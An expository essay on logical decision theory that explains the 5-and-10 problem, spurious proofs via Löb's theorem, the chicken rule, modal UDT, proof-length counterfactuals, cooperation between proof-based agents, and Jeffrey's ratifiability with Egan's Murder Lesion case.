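Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheat slightly in their example. The agent acts on a proof that the five pays more but ignores the obvious proof that the ten pays more, and keeps searching. A fairer agent would act on the first proof it finds that either bill pays more. If it tries short proofs first, it quickly proves that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, so it takes the ten. Step 2 of the derivation fails for this agent, because a proof of P would no longer guarantee that the agent acts on P.

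*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how the order in which an agent checks possible payoffs affects its choice. The agent has a provability oracle, a hypothetical device that instantly determines whether a statement has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that the action provably implies. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent's choice depends on only two numbers for each action, the true payoff and the first payoff it checks.

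If ties go to the ten, the agent takes the five exactly when the first payoff it tries for the ten is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the five. Suppose it starts with 0 for the ten and 5 for the five. A proof of "A()≠10" would make it record 0 for the ten, and it records 5 for the five in any case, so it would take the five and make the proof's conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and the agent takes the five.

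If the agent starts with 0 for both bills, it takes the ten, but for the bad reason that it has proved the five is worthless. A proof of "A()≠5" would make it record 0 for the five and then take the ten, whatever value it had recorded for the ten, even 0. So "A()≠5" is provable.

Starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only order that guarantees the best action, whatever the true payoffs are. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm uses this order, so it works when it evaluates itself, even though it misjudged the program that always returns Low. Suppose it could prove that it won't take some action. It could then also prove that this action leads to the highest payoff, so it would return either this action or another that provably leads to it. Returning this action would contradict the proof, and returning the other would actually get the agent the highest payoff.

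These arguments also require the system to prove what A would find earlier in its search, because otherwise it can't get from "a proof exists" to "A will act on this proof." Benson-Tilsen notes that the system can't always take this step. If it could, the same derivation would prove that A takes the ten as well as the five, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

When the agent stops searching for proofs also matters. Slepnev's 2010 agent compares utilities only after finishing its search. Faced with the two bills, it would find the easy theorem that taking the 10 yields 10, and a spurious theorem that taking the 10 yields 0 could not replace that theorem. The agent loses this protection if its search ends before it finds the useful theorem.

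Limiting the length of proofs doesn't prevent the failure either, although Löb's original theorem is about proofs of any length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for systems with limited resources. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The program DupocBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other player cooperates. When it plays a copy of itself, finding such a proof would make the conclusion true. Such a proof exists for every k above some threshold, so both copies cooperate.

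The self-fulfilling proof helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses Löb's theorem to build a flexible form of mutual cooperation. In the 5-and-10 problem, it hurts the agent. Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the ten by default if its proof search is too short to find anything, but a long enough search finds the spurious proof and makes the agent take the five, leaving it $5 worse off.

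### A searcher that finds the wrong proof

An agent might leave the search to another program and check whatever proof it receives. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, showed that checking isn't enough. A program Q supplies the proof, and the agent A acts on it if it is valid:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) is 1, return 5
    otherwise return 10

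A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
        A(Q())=a implies U()=u, and A(Q())≠a implies U() is at most u:
            return a
    otherwise choose by some other method
```

Slepnev first tried to give A a proof that mentioned A's response to that same proof. This can't work, because the proof would have to contain its own full text plus more text. So the statement instead refers to Q, the program that produces the proof.

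Q searches for a proof of X, the statement that U returns 5 if A returns 1 on receiving Q's proof, and that U returns at most 5 if A returns anything else. Q goes through every possible proof in turn and gives A the first one that proves X. If X is provable, A checks the proof and returns 1, and U returns 5. The first part of X is then true, and the second part is true because its condition is false. The system can therefore prove that if X is provable, X is true, and by Löb's theorem, X is provable. Every proof the agent accepted was valid, but it ends up with 5 when any other action would have brought 10.

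Readers of Slepnev's earlier post had already noticed that a source of true statements could mislead an agent. The 2012 construction shows that restricting the agent to provable statements, which had seemed to be the remedy, isn't enough. Nesov, commenting on the post, traced the danger to Q rejecting the natural arguments and accepting only a spurious one, and to the agent acting on whatever Q finds. Demski and Garrabrant's agent behaves the same way when it ignores every proof that favors the ten.

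Such a searcher could arise by accident. Slepnev imagines adding a long calculation to the branch of U that returns 10. The natural proof that this branch is better must then include the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it. A program that first examined actions likely to have short proofs might therefore find the spurious one first. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead to the right action.

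An agent that looks only for the bad proof is certain to fall into this trap, but it is less clear that an agent searching through all proofs in order of length would. A reader asked whether someone could design a world in which it does, and Slepnev replied that he didn't know. Another reader made several attempts. Slepnev objected to one of them that A might find a different proof earlier, so it wouldn't follow directly from the code that a proof of the spurious statement would make it true. Demski and Garrabrant later asserted that in a sufficiently complicated world the shortest proof will be spurious, but their survey is informal and doesn't construct such a world. They and Slepnev give a good reason to worry about an ordinary search, but they don't prove that it fails.

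### Trusting the shorter proof

One proposed fix is to accept the implication with the shorter proof. If A provably takes the five, then "if A()=10 then U()=10" and "if A()=10 then U()=0" are both provable. The first can be proved from U's code alone, while proving the second requires analyzing A's code to show that A never takes the ten. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that when "if φ then ψ" has a much shorter proof than "if φ then not ψ", ψ is what would happen if φ were true. Slepnev's long calculation had already made this doubtful.

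*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world that pays 5 for action 2. For action 1, it pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "if A()=1 then U()=10", and otherwise takes action 2. Since arithmetic is consistent, one would naturally say that action 1 would have paid 10. But Peano arithmetic proves that it would have paid 0:

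1. Suppose A()=1. By its code, A takes this action only if "if A()=1 then U()=10" is provable.
2. Peano arithmetic can check that A found this proof, so it also proves "A()=1", and therefore "U()=10".
3. U returns 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and U()=0.

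The opposite implication, that action 1 would not yield 0, has no proof. By Garrabrant's rule, then, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received nothing, and arithmetic would even have been inconsistent. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. We can also limit the length of the agent's search so that both implications are provable, but the misleading one still has a much shorter proof.

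According to the diagnosis given with the counterexample, the proof reasons backwards, from the action to the search that would have caused it. This is logically valid, but when we ask what would happen if someone acted differently, we usually hold fixed whatever led up to the act and look only at its effects. The agent in another informal version of the 5-and-10 problem, in LessWrong's entry, reasons backwards in the same way. It knows it optimizes for money, so when it supposes that it chooses the $5, it infers that $5 must be more than $10.

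*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the proof-length conjecture by adding the facts one wants to hold fixed as axioms. In this example, it adds "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and "A()=1". Together these are inconsistent, so they prove every statement, but proving U()=10 takes a few lines, while proving U()=0 requires a proof of Gödel's theorem. The shorter proof now gives the right answer. An update at the top of the post reports that another counterexample defeats this version. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof length into a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. This gives questions about impossible worlds well-defined answers, but a well-defined answer can still be wrong, as the original conjecture's was in the first counterexample.

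### Putting another program in the agent's place

A more direct fix is for the agent to ask what U would return if a simple program that always returns 10 replaced A, rather than what follows from "A()=10". Nothing the agent proves about itself conflicts with this supposition, so the problem caused by Löb's theorem doesn't arise. The agent finds that the program that always returns 5 gets $5 and the one that always returns 10 gets $10, so it takes the $10.

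Benson-Tilsen accepts that replacement gives correct answers in any world where the payoff depends only on what the agent returns. He still has his agent search for statements about itself, because he wants to understand agents that can recognize their own copies by logical deduction. That ability is useful in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs a program B that is written differently from the agent's program A but always returns the same answer. An agent that replaces only A holds the prediction fixed, takes both boxes as a causal decision theorist would, and gets $1,000.

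An agent that uses replacement also misjudges how others respond to its code. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent might read that code and cooperate only with a program whose own cooperation depends on the opponent's. Programs that always cooperate or always defect fail this test, so the agent expects the opponent to defect whichever action it considers. It therefore defects too, even though a program that passed the test could have secured mutual cooperation.

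One could try to replace every copy of the agent at once. In the discussion of Slepnev's malicious searcher, a reader suggested hiding the agent's code from it and treating its output as an unknown variable. Slepnev objected that the agent has to recognize statements about its own output to check a proof, which seems to require its source code. The reader replied that the agent doesn't need its code when the problem already refers to it, as Newcomb's problem does by saying that the predictor predicts "you". According to Demski and Garrabrant, the underlying difficulty is that an agent inside the world can't observe the boundary between itself and everything else. Someone who writes a decision problem has already drawn that boundary and can easily substitute a different agent.

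Soares and Fallenstein consider giving the agent a diagram of its world in which its algorithm appears as a single node. Everything that runs the algorithm depends on that node, so changing the node's value changes every copy. But someone has to draw the diagram, and it isn't clear how the agent would recognize its algorithm in a copy that was written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. Programs that only resemble the agent are harder still to handle. An opponent might do the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or might base its decision on an imperfect model of the agent without running the agent's code. Working out what such an opponent would do if the agent's algorithm returned something else requires an account of how changing one logical fact affects another, which the diagram was supposed to provide.

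## Can an agent be built so that it cannot prove its choice in advance?

In 2011, Nesov proposed a remedy for spurious counterfactuals that still lets the agent reason about itself. The harmful proofs in the 5-and-10 problem depend on a proof of "A()≠10", so he added a rule to block it. Under this chicken rule, the agent immediately takes any action that its formal system proves it won't take. The name comes from the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The agent similarly threatens to make any such theorem false, so a sound system cannot prove one.

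### Three steps and an oracle

Slepnev (2011) built the rule into a complete agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent can ask a provability oracle whether a statement has a proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic. The agent program A works in three steps:

1. For each action a in turn, ask whether "A()≠a" has a proof. If it does, return a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that "A()=a implies U()=u" has a proof. If some action has no such u, give up.
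3. Return the action with the highest u.

The oracle removes a weakness of Slepnev's earlier agent, which searched through proofs up to a maximum length. He calls that length a "magic constant" because one can't work it out from the world program U alone. But without an oracle, an agent with no limit might search forever for a proof that doesn't exist, or stop too early at a spurious one.

One reader doubted that the set-up made sense, since A queries the oracle about A itself. No halting oracle can answer every question about programs that call it. Slepnev replied that A uses the oracle only to check whether a search for a certain proof would ever finish, and such a search is an ordinary program that doesn't call the oracle. The statements it tries to prove do mention the oracle, but the formal system needs very few assumptions about it, perhaps only that it always gives the same answer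 to the same question.

In Newcomb's problem, two lemmas show that this agent takes one box.

**Lemma 1.** As before, Peano arithmetic proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" from the code of U alone.

**Lemma 2.** Peano arithmetic proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it proved "A()=1 implies U()=42". By Lemma 1, it also proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000". U returns only one number, so A()=1 leads to a contradiction, and Peano arithmetic proves "A()≠1". But then A returns 1 in step 1, which makes "A()≠1" false. Peano arithmetic is sound, so it can't prove a false statement, and the supposed proof can't exist.

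The agent therefore gets past step 1, finds exactly one utility for each action in step 2, and returns 1 in step 3. A program that always returns 1 would also earn the million, but Slepnev's agent can handle other problems without modification. In the 5-and-10 problem, a proof that the ten yields 0 would again give a proof of "A()≠10", and the agent would respond by taking the ten. The Löb's theorem argument that led Demski and Garrabrant's agent to take the five no longer works, because it depended on the agent doing so once the spurious proof existed.

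### A threat the agent never carries out

If the formal system is sound, step 1 never makes A return anything. Only a proof of "A()≠a" could trigger it, and A would then return a, making the proof's conclusion false. The rule works through what A would do if such a proof existed, just as a credible threat can work without being carried out.

Slepnev first wrote that carrying out the threat would make the system inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. A consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, if we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the enlarged system is still consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Suppose A reasons in this system about Newcomb's problem and checks action 1 before action 2.

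1. The enlarged system proves that it is itself inconsistent, and so that it proves every statement, including "A()≠1".
2. It concludes that A returns 1 in step 1, and therefore proves "A()≠2".
3. In fact the system is consistent, and since it proves "A()=1" it doesn't prove "A()≠1". A finds no such proof and goes on to check action 2.
4. A finds the proof of "A()≠2", returns 2, and leaves with $1,000.

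Here A carries out its threat and loses $999,000. Commenters on Slepnev's post worked out the general pattern. A false proof about the first action A checks makes the system inconsistent, but a false proof about the second may show only that adding an axiom asserting the system's consistency would make it inconsistent.

An agent that uses a sound system can't prove what it will do. If Peano arithmetic proved "A()=1", it would also prove "A()≠2", and A would return 2. But the action isn't random, and someone using a stronger system can always know more about it than the agent can prove. For example, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, so it can also prove Lemma 2 and "A()=1". If A reasons in ZFC instead, it still takes one box, but proving this requires assuming that ZFC is sound as well.

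In the comments on the post, Nesov explained that the rule gives the agent a separate, consistent theory of what follows from each action. Under the rule, Peano arithmetic doesn't prove "A()≠a" for any action a, so adding "A()=a" as an axiom doesn't create a contradiction. Without the rule, the theory for an action that the agent provably avoids would contain every statement, and comparing the utilities in it would be pointless.

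### The same rule without an oracle

A real program can't consult an oracle. To adapt the rule, Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, starts from the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts. If such a universal predictor existed, a program could run the predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. An agent can do the same with any real predictor it can simulate. A predictor that makes only predictions it can prove will make none about this agent, so it need not be wrong.

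An agent without an oracle only has to avoid predicting its choice until it has made it. Nesov makes this precise with three quantities.

- L is a length that covers the proofs we want the agent to find, such as the two theorems in Lemma 1.
- N is the number of steps the agent needs to go through every proof of length up to L, starting with the shortest.
- M is a larger number of steps, enough to go through every proof slightly longer than 2L.

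The useful proofs in Newcomb's problem don't depend on A's code, so we can write them out and know L. By step N, the agent has found them and can decide. In the finite diagonal step, the agent runs the proof search in advance for a fixed number of steps and contradicts any prediction it finds about its own action. Running this search for N steps stops the agent from predicting its choice before it decides, but the agent could still find a spurious conditional, so Nesov extends the search to M steps.

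Suppose the agent could find a proof of "A()=1 implies U()=0" within N steps. That proof and the useful proof of "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" would each have length at most L. Combining them with a few extra lines would give a proof of "A()≠1" slightly longer than 2L. The agent would find this proof within M steps and return 1, contradicting the proof, which can't happen if the system is sound. So the agent finds no spurious conditional before it decides, and it chooses using the useful theorems.

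Nesov's construction removes the need for an oracle in principle, but it requires so much computation that nobody could run it on a problem of any size. If proofs are texts in an alphabet of 30 symbols and L is 1,000, there are roughly 30^1000 texts to check in the first N steps. If joining two proofs takes another 50 symbols, M has to cover about 30^2050 texts, which is more than the square of that number.

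A reader, endoself, pointed out that the threshold M is part of the agent's code, so increasing it might make proofs about the agent longer, and L would then have to increase too. Nesov agreed that this could happen, although it doesn't in Newcomb's problem, where the useful proofs don't involve A's code. They would if the predictor ran a differently written program B, because proving that A and B return the same value requires analyzing the code of both. With the numbers above, M written out in full has about 2,050 digits in base 30, too many for a proof limited to 1,000 symbols. Allowing longer proofs wouldn't help, since M would gain two digits for each symbol added to L. A short formula such as "30^2050" avoids writing out the digits, but it doesn't shorten a proof that must follow A through all M steps of its search. The method needs a value of L that is still large enough after M has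 been calculated from it.

### Knowing that the other player will do the same

The rule prevents the agent from proving which action it will take, but it can still prove what will happen if it takes a particular action. Nesov notes that this is enough for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. "I cooperate" must stay unprovable until the agent decides, but "if I cooperate, so does the other player" can have a short proof. When both players run the same program A on the same input, the proof is trivial, because two calls to A return the same value, whatever that value is.

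In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan (2012) studies a less trivial case by rewriting Slepnev's model as formulas of arithmetic. Both players follow the same formula, but each has its own position in the game and tries to maximize its own payoff. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player first applies the chicken rule to both actions in the same order. It then cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that cooperating gives it a higher payoff than defecting, and otherwise defects.

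Peano arithmetic can prove that the two players act alike by considering three cases.

- If Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, it proves everything, so both players take the action they check first.
- If it is consistent but would become inconsistent with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent", both players take the action they check second.
- Otherwise, the chicken rule doesn't apply, and both rely on what they can prove about payoffs. Suppose one player cooperates. Cooperating pays it 1 or −1 and defecting pays it 2 or 0, so it must have a proof that cooperating pays 1 and defecting pays 0. This means that the other player cooperates if it does and defects if it does. The statement is the same from the other player's side, so the other player also has a proof that cooperating pays more, and cooperates too.

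We believe only the last case is real. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, but the argument doesn't require it to, because the players act alike in every case. Cooperating therefore yields 1 and defecting yields 0, so both players cooperate. Peano arithmetic never proves that either player cooperates. The proof depends on both players checking their actions in the same order, and changing that order leads to a serious objection.

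### What happens without the rule

A better design may not let an agent do without the chicken rule. The only safe search order in Benson-Tilsen's design starts with the highest payoff, and he compares it to playing chicken. His argument extends to other designs, as long as the agent learns about its world only by asking the oracle which payoffs each action provably implies, and always reaches a decision whatever the oracle answers.

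In the five-and-ten problem, if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent won't take a bill, the oracle answers yes to every payoff for that bill. Otherwise, it answers yes only to the true payoff. Suppose the agent would take the five if the oracle answered yes to every payoff for both bills, and also if it answered yes only to $5 for the five but yes to every payoff for the ten. Taking the five in the second case breaks the chicken rule, under which the agent would take the ten.

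1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A()≠10".
2. Then the oracle says yes to every payoff for the ten. For the five, it says yes either to every payoff or only to $5.
3. In both cases the agent takes the five, so A()≠10.
4. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if "A()≠10" is provable, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A()≠10" is provable, and the agent takes the five.

None of these steps depends on what the ten is actually worth, so the agent will still take the five if we replace the ten with a check for $1,000,000. To do well in every such world, the agent has to take the second action when the oracle returns yes for every payoff of that action. By the same argument, an agent with more than two actions must be ready to take each of them on this condition before it compares payoffs. The order in which it checks them can depend on the payoffs it has already found.

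This doesn't prove that every good agent in any world must play chicken. An agent might fail to halt on answers that the oracle never gives and still choose well. The argument also assumes that Peano arithmetic can prove the utility of each action. This often fails when another agent has an oracle, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that the other agent's oracle ever answers no.

### Modal UDT

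An agent can follow the rule without a separate step for it. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) describes such an agent in provability logic, a formal language in which □P means "Peano arithmetic proves P". In the simplest version, the agent is a sentence A, which is true if the agent takes one action and false if it takes the other. O is the sentence "the agent gets the outcome it wants". Slepnev defines A to be true exactly when Peano arithmetic proves "if A, then O", written □(A → O).

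If O is the same as A, then "if A, then O" is trivially provable, so A and O are both true. If O is "not A", then A is true only if Peano arithmetic proves "if A, then not A", which is equivalent to "not A". A sound system can't prove "not A" when A is true, so A is false and O is true. In both cases, A takes the value that produces the desired outcome, O.

A theorem of provability logic guarantees that a self-referential definition like this has a solution, as long as the sentence being defined appears only inside □ in its definition. Any two solutions are provably equivalent. A computer can work out whether the solution is true, so we can calculate what the agent would do with a provability oracle even though nobody has one.

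With more actions and outcomes, this becomes modal UDT. Like Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm, it goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that provably leads to each, and takes the first such action it finds. If it finds none, it takes a default action.

Slepnev wrote in the comments that he had forgotten why the earlier models needed the chicken rule. Abram Demski pointed out that modal UDT includes a form of it. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome, which gives the agent a reason to take it. The 2011 agent needed an explicit rule because it looked for only one utility per action and could have stopped at one that was too low.

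The implicit rule is a little weaker, as Benja Fallenstein showed in the same discussion. Suppose $10 and $5 are the only outcomes on the agent's list, and it checks the ten before the five. It immediately finds a proof that taking the ten yields $10, the best outcome, so Peano arithmetic can prove that it takes the ten. Peano arithmetic can then also prove that the five would yield $10, but this spurious proof is harmless because the agent already gets the best outcome. Slepnev accepted the correction that modal UDT either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. If we add an impossible outcome of $20 to the list, the agent still takes the ten but can no longer prove that it will, because a proof that it won't take the five would also give it a proof that the five yields $20, and it would then take the five.

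Modal UDT is limited by what the system it reasons in can prove. Suppose a world rewards action 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Action 1 is the right choice, but Peano arithmetic can't prove it, so the agent takes its default action, which may be the wrong one. Adding "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an axiom solves the problem. More generally, suppose Peano arithmetic proves that the payoff depends only on the action and not on how the agent chose it. Then adding a true statement of what each action leads to is always enough to make modal UDT choose the best action. This shows that the agent uses information well once it has it, but it doesn't help a designer choose which axiom to add in a world nobody has analyzed.

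### When the agent asks about the wrong worlds

Some critics regard the chicken rule as a patch that blocks one kind of contradiction without explaining what "if the agent took the ten" should mean. One version of the complaint involves an agent that always pictures the number on a bill just before taking it. If a brain scan proved that the agent will picture a 5, supposing that it takes the ten would lead to a contradiction, since it would have to picture a 10 as well. This contradiction doesn't start from a proof about the agent's action. Slepnev's agent can still handle the case, because deriving a contradiction from "A()=10" proves "A()≠10", which triggers the rule. But the broader complaint is right, as another variant of the 5-and-10 problem shows.

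In this world, action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10 unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it pays nothing. Any agent that takes action 1 gets $10, because there can't be a proof that it won't. A program that always takes action 1 would therefore get $10, but modal UDT takes action 2 and gets $5.

To see why, let Q be the statement "if A takes action 1, then Peano arithmetic proves that A does not take action 1".

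1. Suppose Q is provable. By the rules of this world, "if A takes action 1, it gets nothing" is then provable too.
2. Suppose also that A takes action 1. A's search goes down from $10 and would stop at the latest when it found the easy proof that action 2 pays $5. So A must have found a proof that action 1 pays $10 or $5.
3. Together with the proof that action 1 pays nothing, this gives a proof that A does not take action 1. So Q is true.
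4. Peano arithmetic can follow these steps, so it proves that if Q is provable, then Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.
5. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that action 1 pays nothing. If A took action 1 anyway, Q would give a proof that it doesn't, which is impossible in a sound system. So A takes action 2.

The chicken rule prevents the agent from proving that it will avoid action 1, but the way the rule keeps action 1 possible causes a different failure. A model of Peano arithmetic is a mathematical structure in which all its axioms are true, and a statement is provable exactly when it is true in every model. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Others contain additional "numbers", some of which can count as proofs within the model even though no such proofs really exist. Since "A does not take action 1" isn't provable, A takes action 1 in some model. But A does so only in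 models that contain a false proof that it won't, because the chicken rule then makes it take the action.

When modal UDT evaluates action 1, it therefore considers worlds in which it takes that action only because it has proved that it won't. In most problems this makes no difference, because the payoff doesn't depend on why the agent acted. In this problem the payoff does depend on the reason, and it is zero for action 1 in all those worlds.

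One reply is to give the agent stronger axioms. If it can assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, it takes action 1 in this world and gets $10. But one could then build a similar world whose payoff depends on what the stronger system proves. Another reply is that no agent does well in every world. For any agent, one can design a world that pays for doing the opposite of what that agent does, where a simple program will always beat it. That reply is weaker here, since the agent would have done better by taking its other action. The agent also gets no warning that anything is wrong, because it finds exactly one payoff for each action, even though one of the payoffs is wrong. In the world that depended on consistency, it found no theorem about either action.

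### Checking the actions in a different order

In 2013, a contributor to LessWrong objected that the same strange models cause trouble when two agents meet. Slepnev's algorithm doesn't specify the order in which step 1 checks the actions, but the order can matter. Suppose A checks defecting first, and A′ is the same except that it checks cooperating first. Each agent cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, but when they play each other, A gives up without choosing.

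In some models of Peano arithmetic, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and everything is provable. In such a model, both agents take the first action they check, so A defects and A′ cooperates. With Nisan's payoffs, A gets 2 and A′ gets −1. A theorem must be true in every model, so if A can prove any payoff for defecting, that payoff must be 2, and if A′ can prove any payoff for cooperating, it must be −1.

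Suppose A had a proof that defecting pays 2. No other payoff is higher, so A would defect. It would then have to receive 2, which it can only do if A′ cooperates. But A′ won't cooperate for a payoff of −1 when defecting pays at least 0. So A has no such proof. It can't find any utility for defecting, and it gives up in step 2.

An agent's checking order matters even in a sound system, where no proof ever triggers the chicken rule. The order determines what the agent does in models where everything is provable, and every theorem about the agent must hold in those models too. Nisan's players could cooperate only because they would also have acted alike in those models.

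One reader suggested that both agents could go through all theorems and act on the first one that rules out an action. The contributor replied that this helps only if Peano arithmetic can prove that both would find the same action first, which it may be unable to do if they search in different orders. The reader also asked whether an agent with a more powerful oracle could drop the rule and take the action with the highest provable lower bound on its utility. This fails because if Peano arithmetic proved that the agent would return an error, it would prove every bound for every action, so there would be no highest bound and the agent would return an error. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore does prove that the agent would return an error.

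Slepnev had claimed only that his proof applied to identical players. He replied that UDT is essentially a theory for a single agent looking for copies of itself, and that games between different agents probably need a new idea. One alternative is to build agents specifically for such games. The agents in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* can cooperate with opponents whose code differs from theirs, and they never cooperate with one that defects. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem makes cooperation possible for agents with limited resources too. Proofs can therefore support cooperation between different programs, but these results don't fix the agent Slepnev designed to work in many kinds of world.

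### An agent that can't know its own choice

Benson-Tilsen also finds the chicken rule unattractive because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. The rule also prevents anyone else who reasons in the same system from proving what the agent will choose. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box only if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will take one box. If there were such a proof for modal UDT, there would also be a proof that it won't take both boxes, and so a spurious proof that taking both would pay $1,001,000. The agent would then take both. So no such proof exists, and the predictor leaves the box empty.

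The agent can't prove that the box is empty, because proving that Peano arithmetic fails to prove something would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It therefore finds no theorem about what either action pays and takes its default action. It gets $1,000 if the default is to take both boxes and nothing if the default is to take one. A program that always takes one box would get $1 million. The researchers who studied this case initially thought they had proved a different result by hand. They found their mistake after a program that calculates modal UDT's choices gave a different answer.

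One answer to the complaint is that the agent loses only a proof of its choice within one formal system. It still knows what follows from each option, which is what it needs in order to choose. Nesov suggests that control may consist of this combination. On this view, an agent controls an event if it can't predict the event outright but can predict it given each of its own possible actions. This fits Newcomb's problem well, where the agent can't prove whether the box is full but can prove that it is full if it takes one box. An agent can also sometimes prove its choice safely, as modal UDT does when it can already prove that an action leads to the best outcome on its list.

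The strongest answer is that agents without the rule do badly in some very simple worlds. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a small piece of evidence that an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs may have to limit its self-knowledge, and as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about those consequences. He leaves open whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Slepnev's argument for the rule would be of limited use to such an agent, because Lemma 2 relies on the soundness of Peano arithmetic, which an agent that reasons only in Peano arithmetic can't prove.

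## When is an intention reliable evidence of what will be done?

If a sound system proves what an agent will do, the agent will do it. People who predict one another, or themselves, usually have no such proof and rely on intentions, which are normally good evidence. Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, explains this by people's limited time to think and their need to coordinate with others. They therefore settle their plans early and are rationally reluctant to reconsider them. Often they don't ask whether to reconsider, because they have habits about when to do so.

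An intention can still fail to lead to the act. The agent may keep deliberating and notice something it had missed. It may also make a slip or lose its nerve. Sometimes the intention itself gives the agent a reason to abandon it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a plan to take one box suggests that the box contains the $1 million, which may tempt the agent to take the other box's $1,000 too. More care can prevent slips, but it can't remove a reason that comes from having the plan.

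### Deciding on an act and performing it

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), added a test for such plans to the second edition in 1983. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best when the agent supposes that its decision to take that option is final. Joyce writes U(B ‖ A) for the utility the agent would expect from B once it had irrevocably decided on A. Option A is ratifiable if U(A ‖ A) is at least as high as U(B ‖ A) for every alternative B. To make this comparison, the agent must imagine deciding on A and then doing B, so the test treats deciding and acting as separate events.

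Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate about what the agent decides, but can't foresee a slip between the decision and the act. An agent that has decided to take one box believes the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. Taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If the agent has decided to take both, the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full. Taking both is worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey's evidential agent therefore ends up taking both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes the rule's purpose as leading evidential agents to the acts they would choose if the probabilities they gave to states of the world didn't depend on their acts.

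The result changes if the predictor also foresees slips. An agent that decided on one box but took both would then probably find the opaque box empty. The comparison becomes the evidential agent's original one, $990,000 against $11,000, so one-boxing passes the test and two-boxing fails it. The payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are the same in both versions, which differ only in the event she predicts.

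### Murder Lesion

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan published several cases in which deciding on an act is evidence that the act will turn out badly. The best known is Murder Lesion. In Joyce's numerical version, an agent has a gun aimed at King Alfred. Killing him would bring a golden age, worth 10, while shooting and missing would bring torture, worth −10. Refraining is worth 0. In the agent's population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they always miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot. Only 10% of the others shoot, but they never miss.

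Before the agent decides, the chance that it has the lesion is 0.3. The causal expected utility of shooting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, which is higher than for refraining. But a decision to shoot is evidence of the lesion. The share of people who have the lesion and shoot is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the share who shoot without it is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Among shooters, the probability of the lesion is therefore 0.21/0.28 = 0.75.

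Once an agent has decided to shoot, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × P(L | S), where L is having the lesion and S is deciding to shoot. Refraining is worth 0, so shooting is ratifiable exactly when P(L | S) is at most one half. If P(L | S) is 0.75, shooting is worth −5, and the agent would rather refrain. Refraining isn't ratifiable either, because only 12.5% of those who refrain have the lesion, so an agent that has decided to refrain would expect 7.5 from shooting.

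Tossing a coin doesn't help. If the coin is independent of the lesion, an agent that decides to follow it still has a 0.3 chance of having the lesion. Shooting outright is then worth 4 and following a fair coin is worth 2, so the agent wants to abandon the coin as well.

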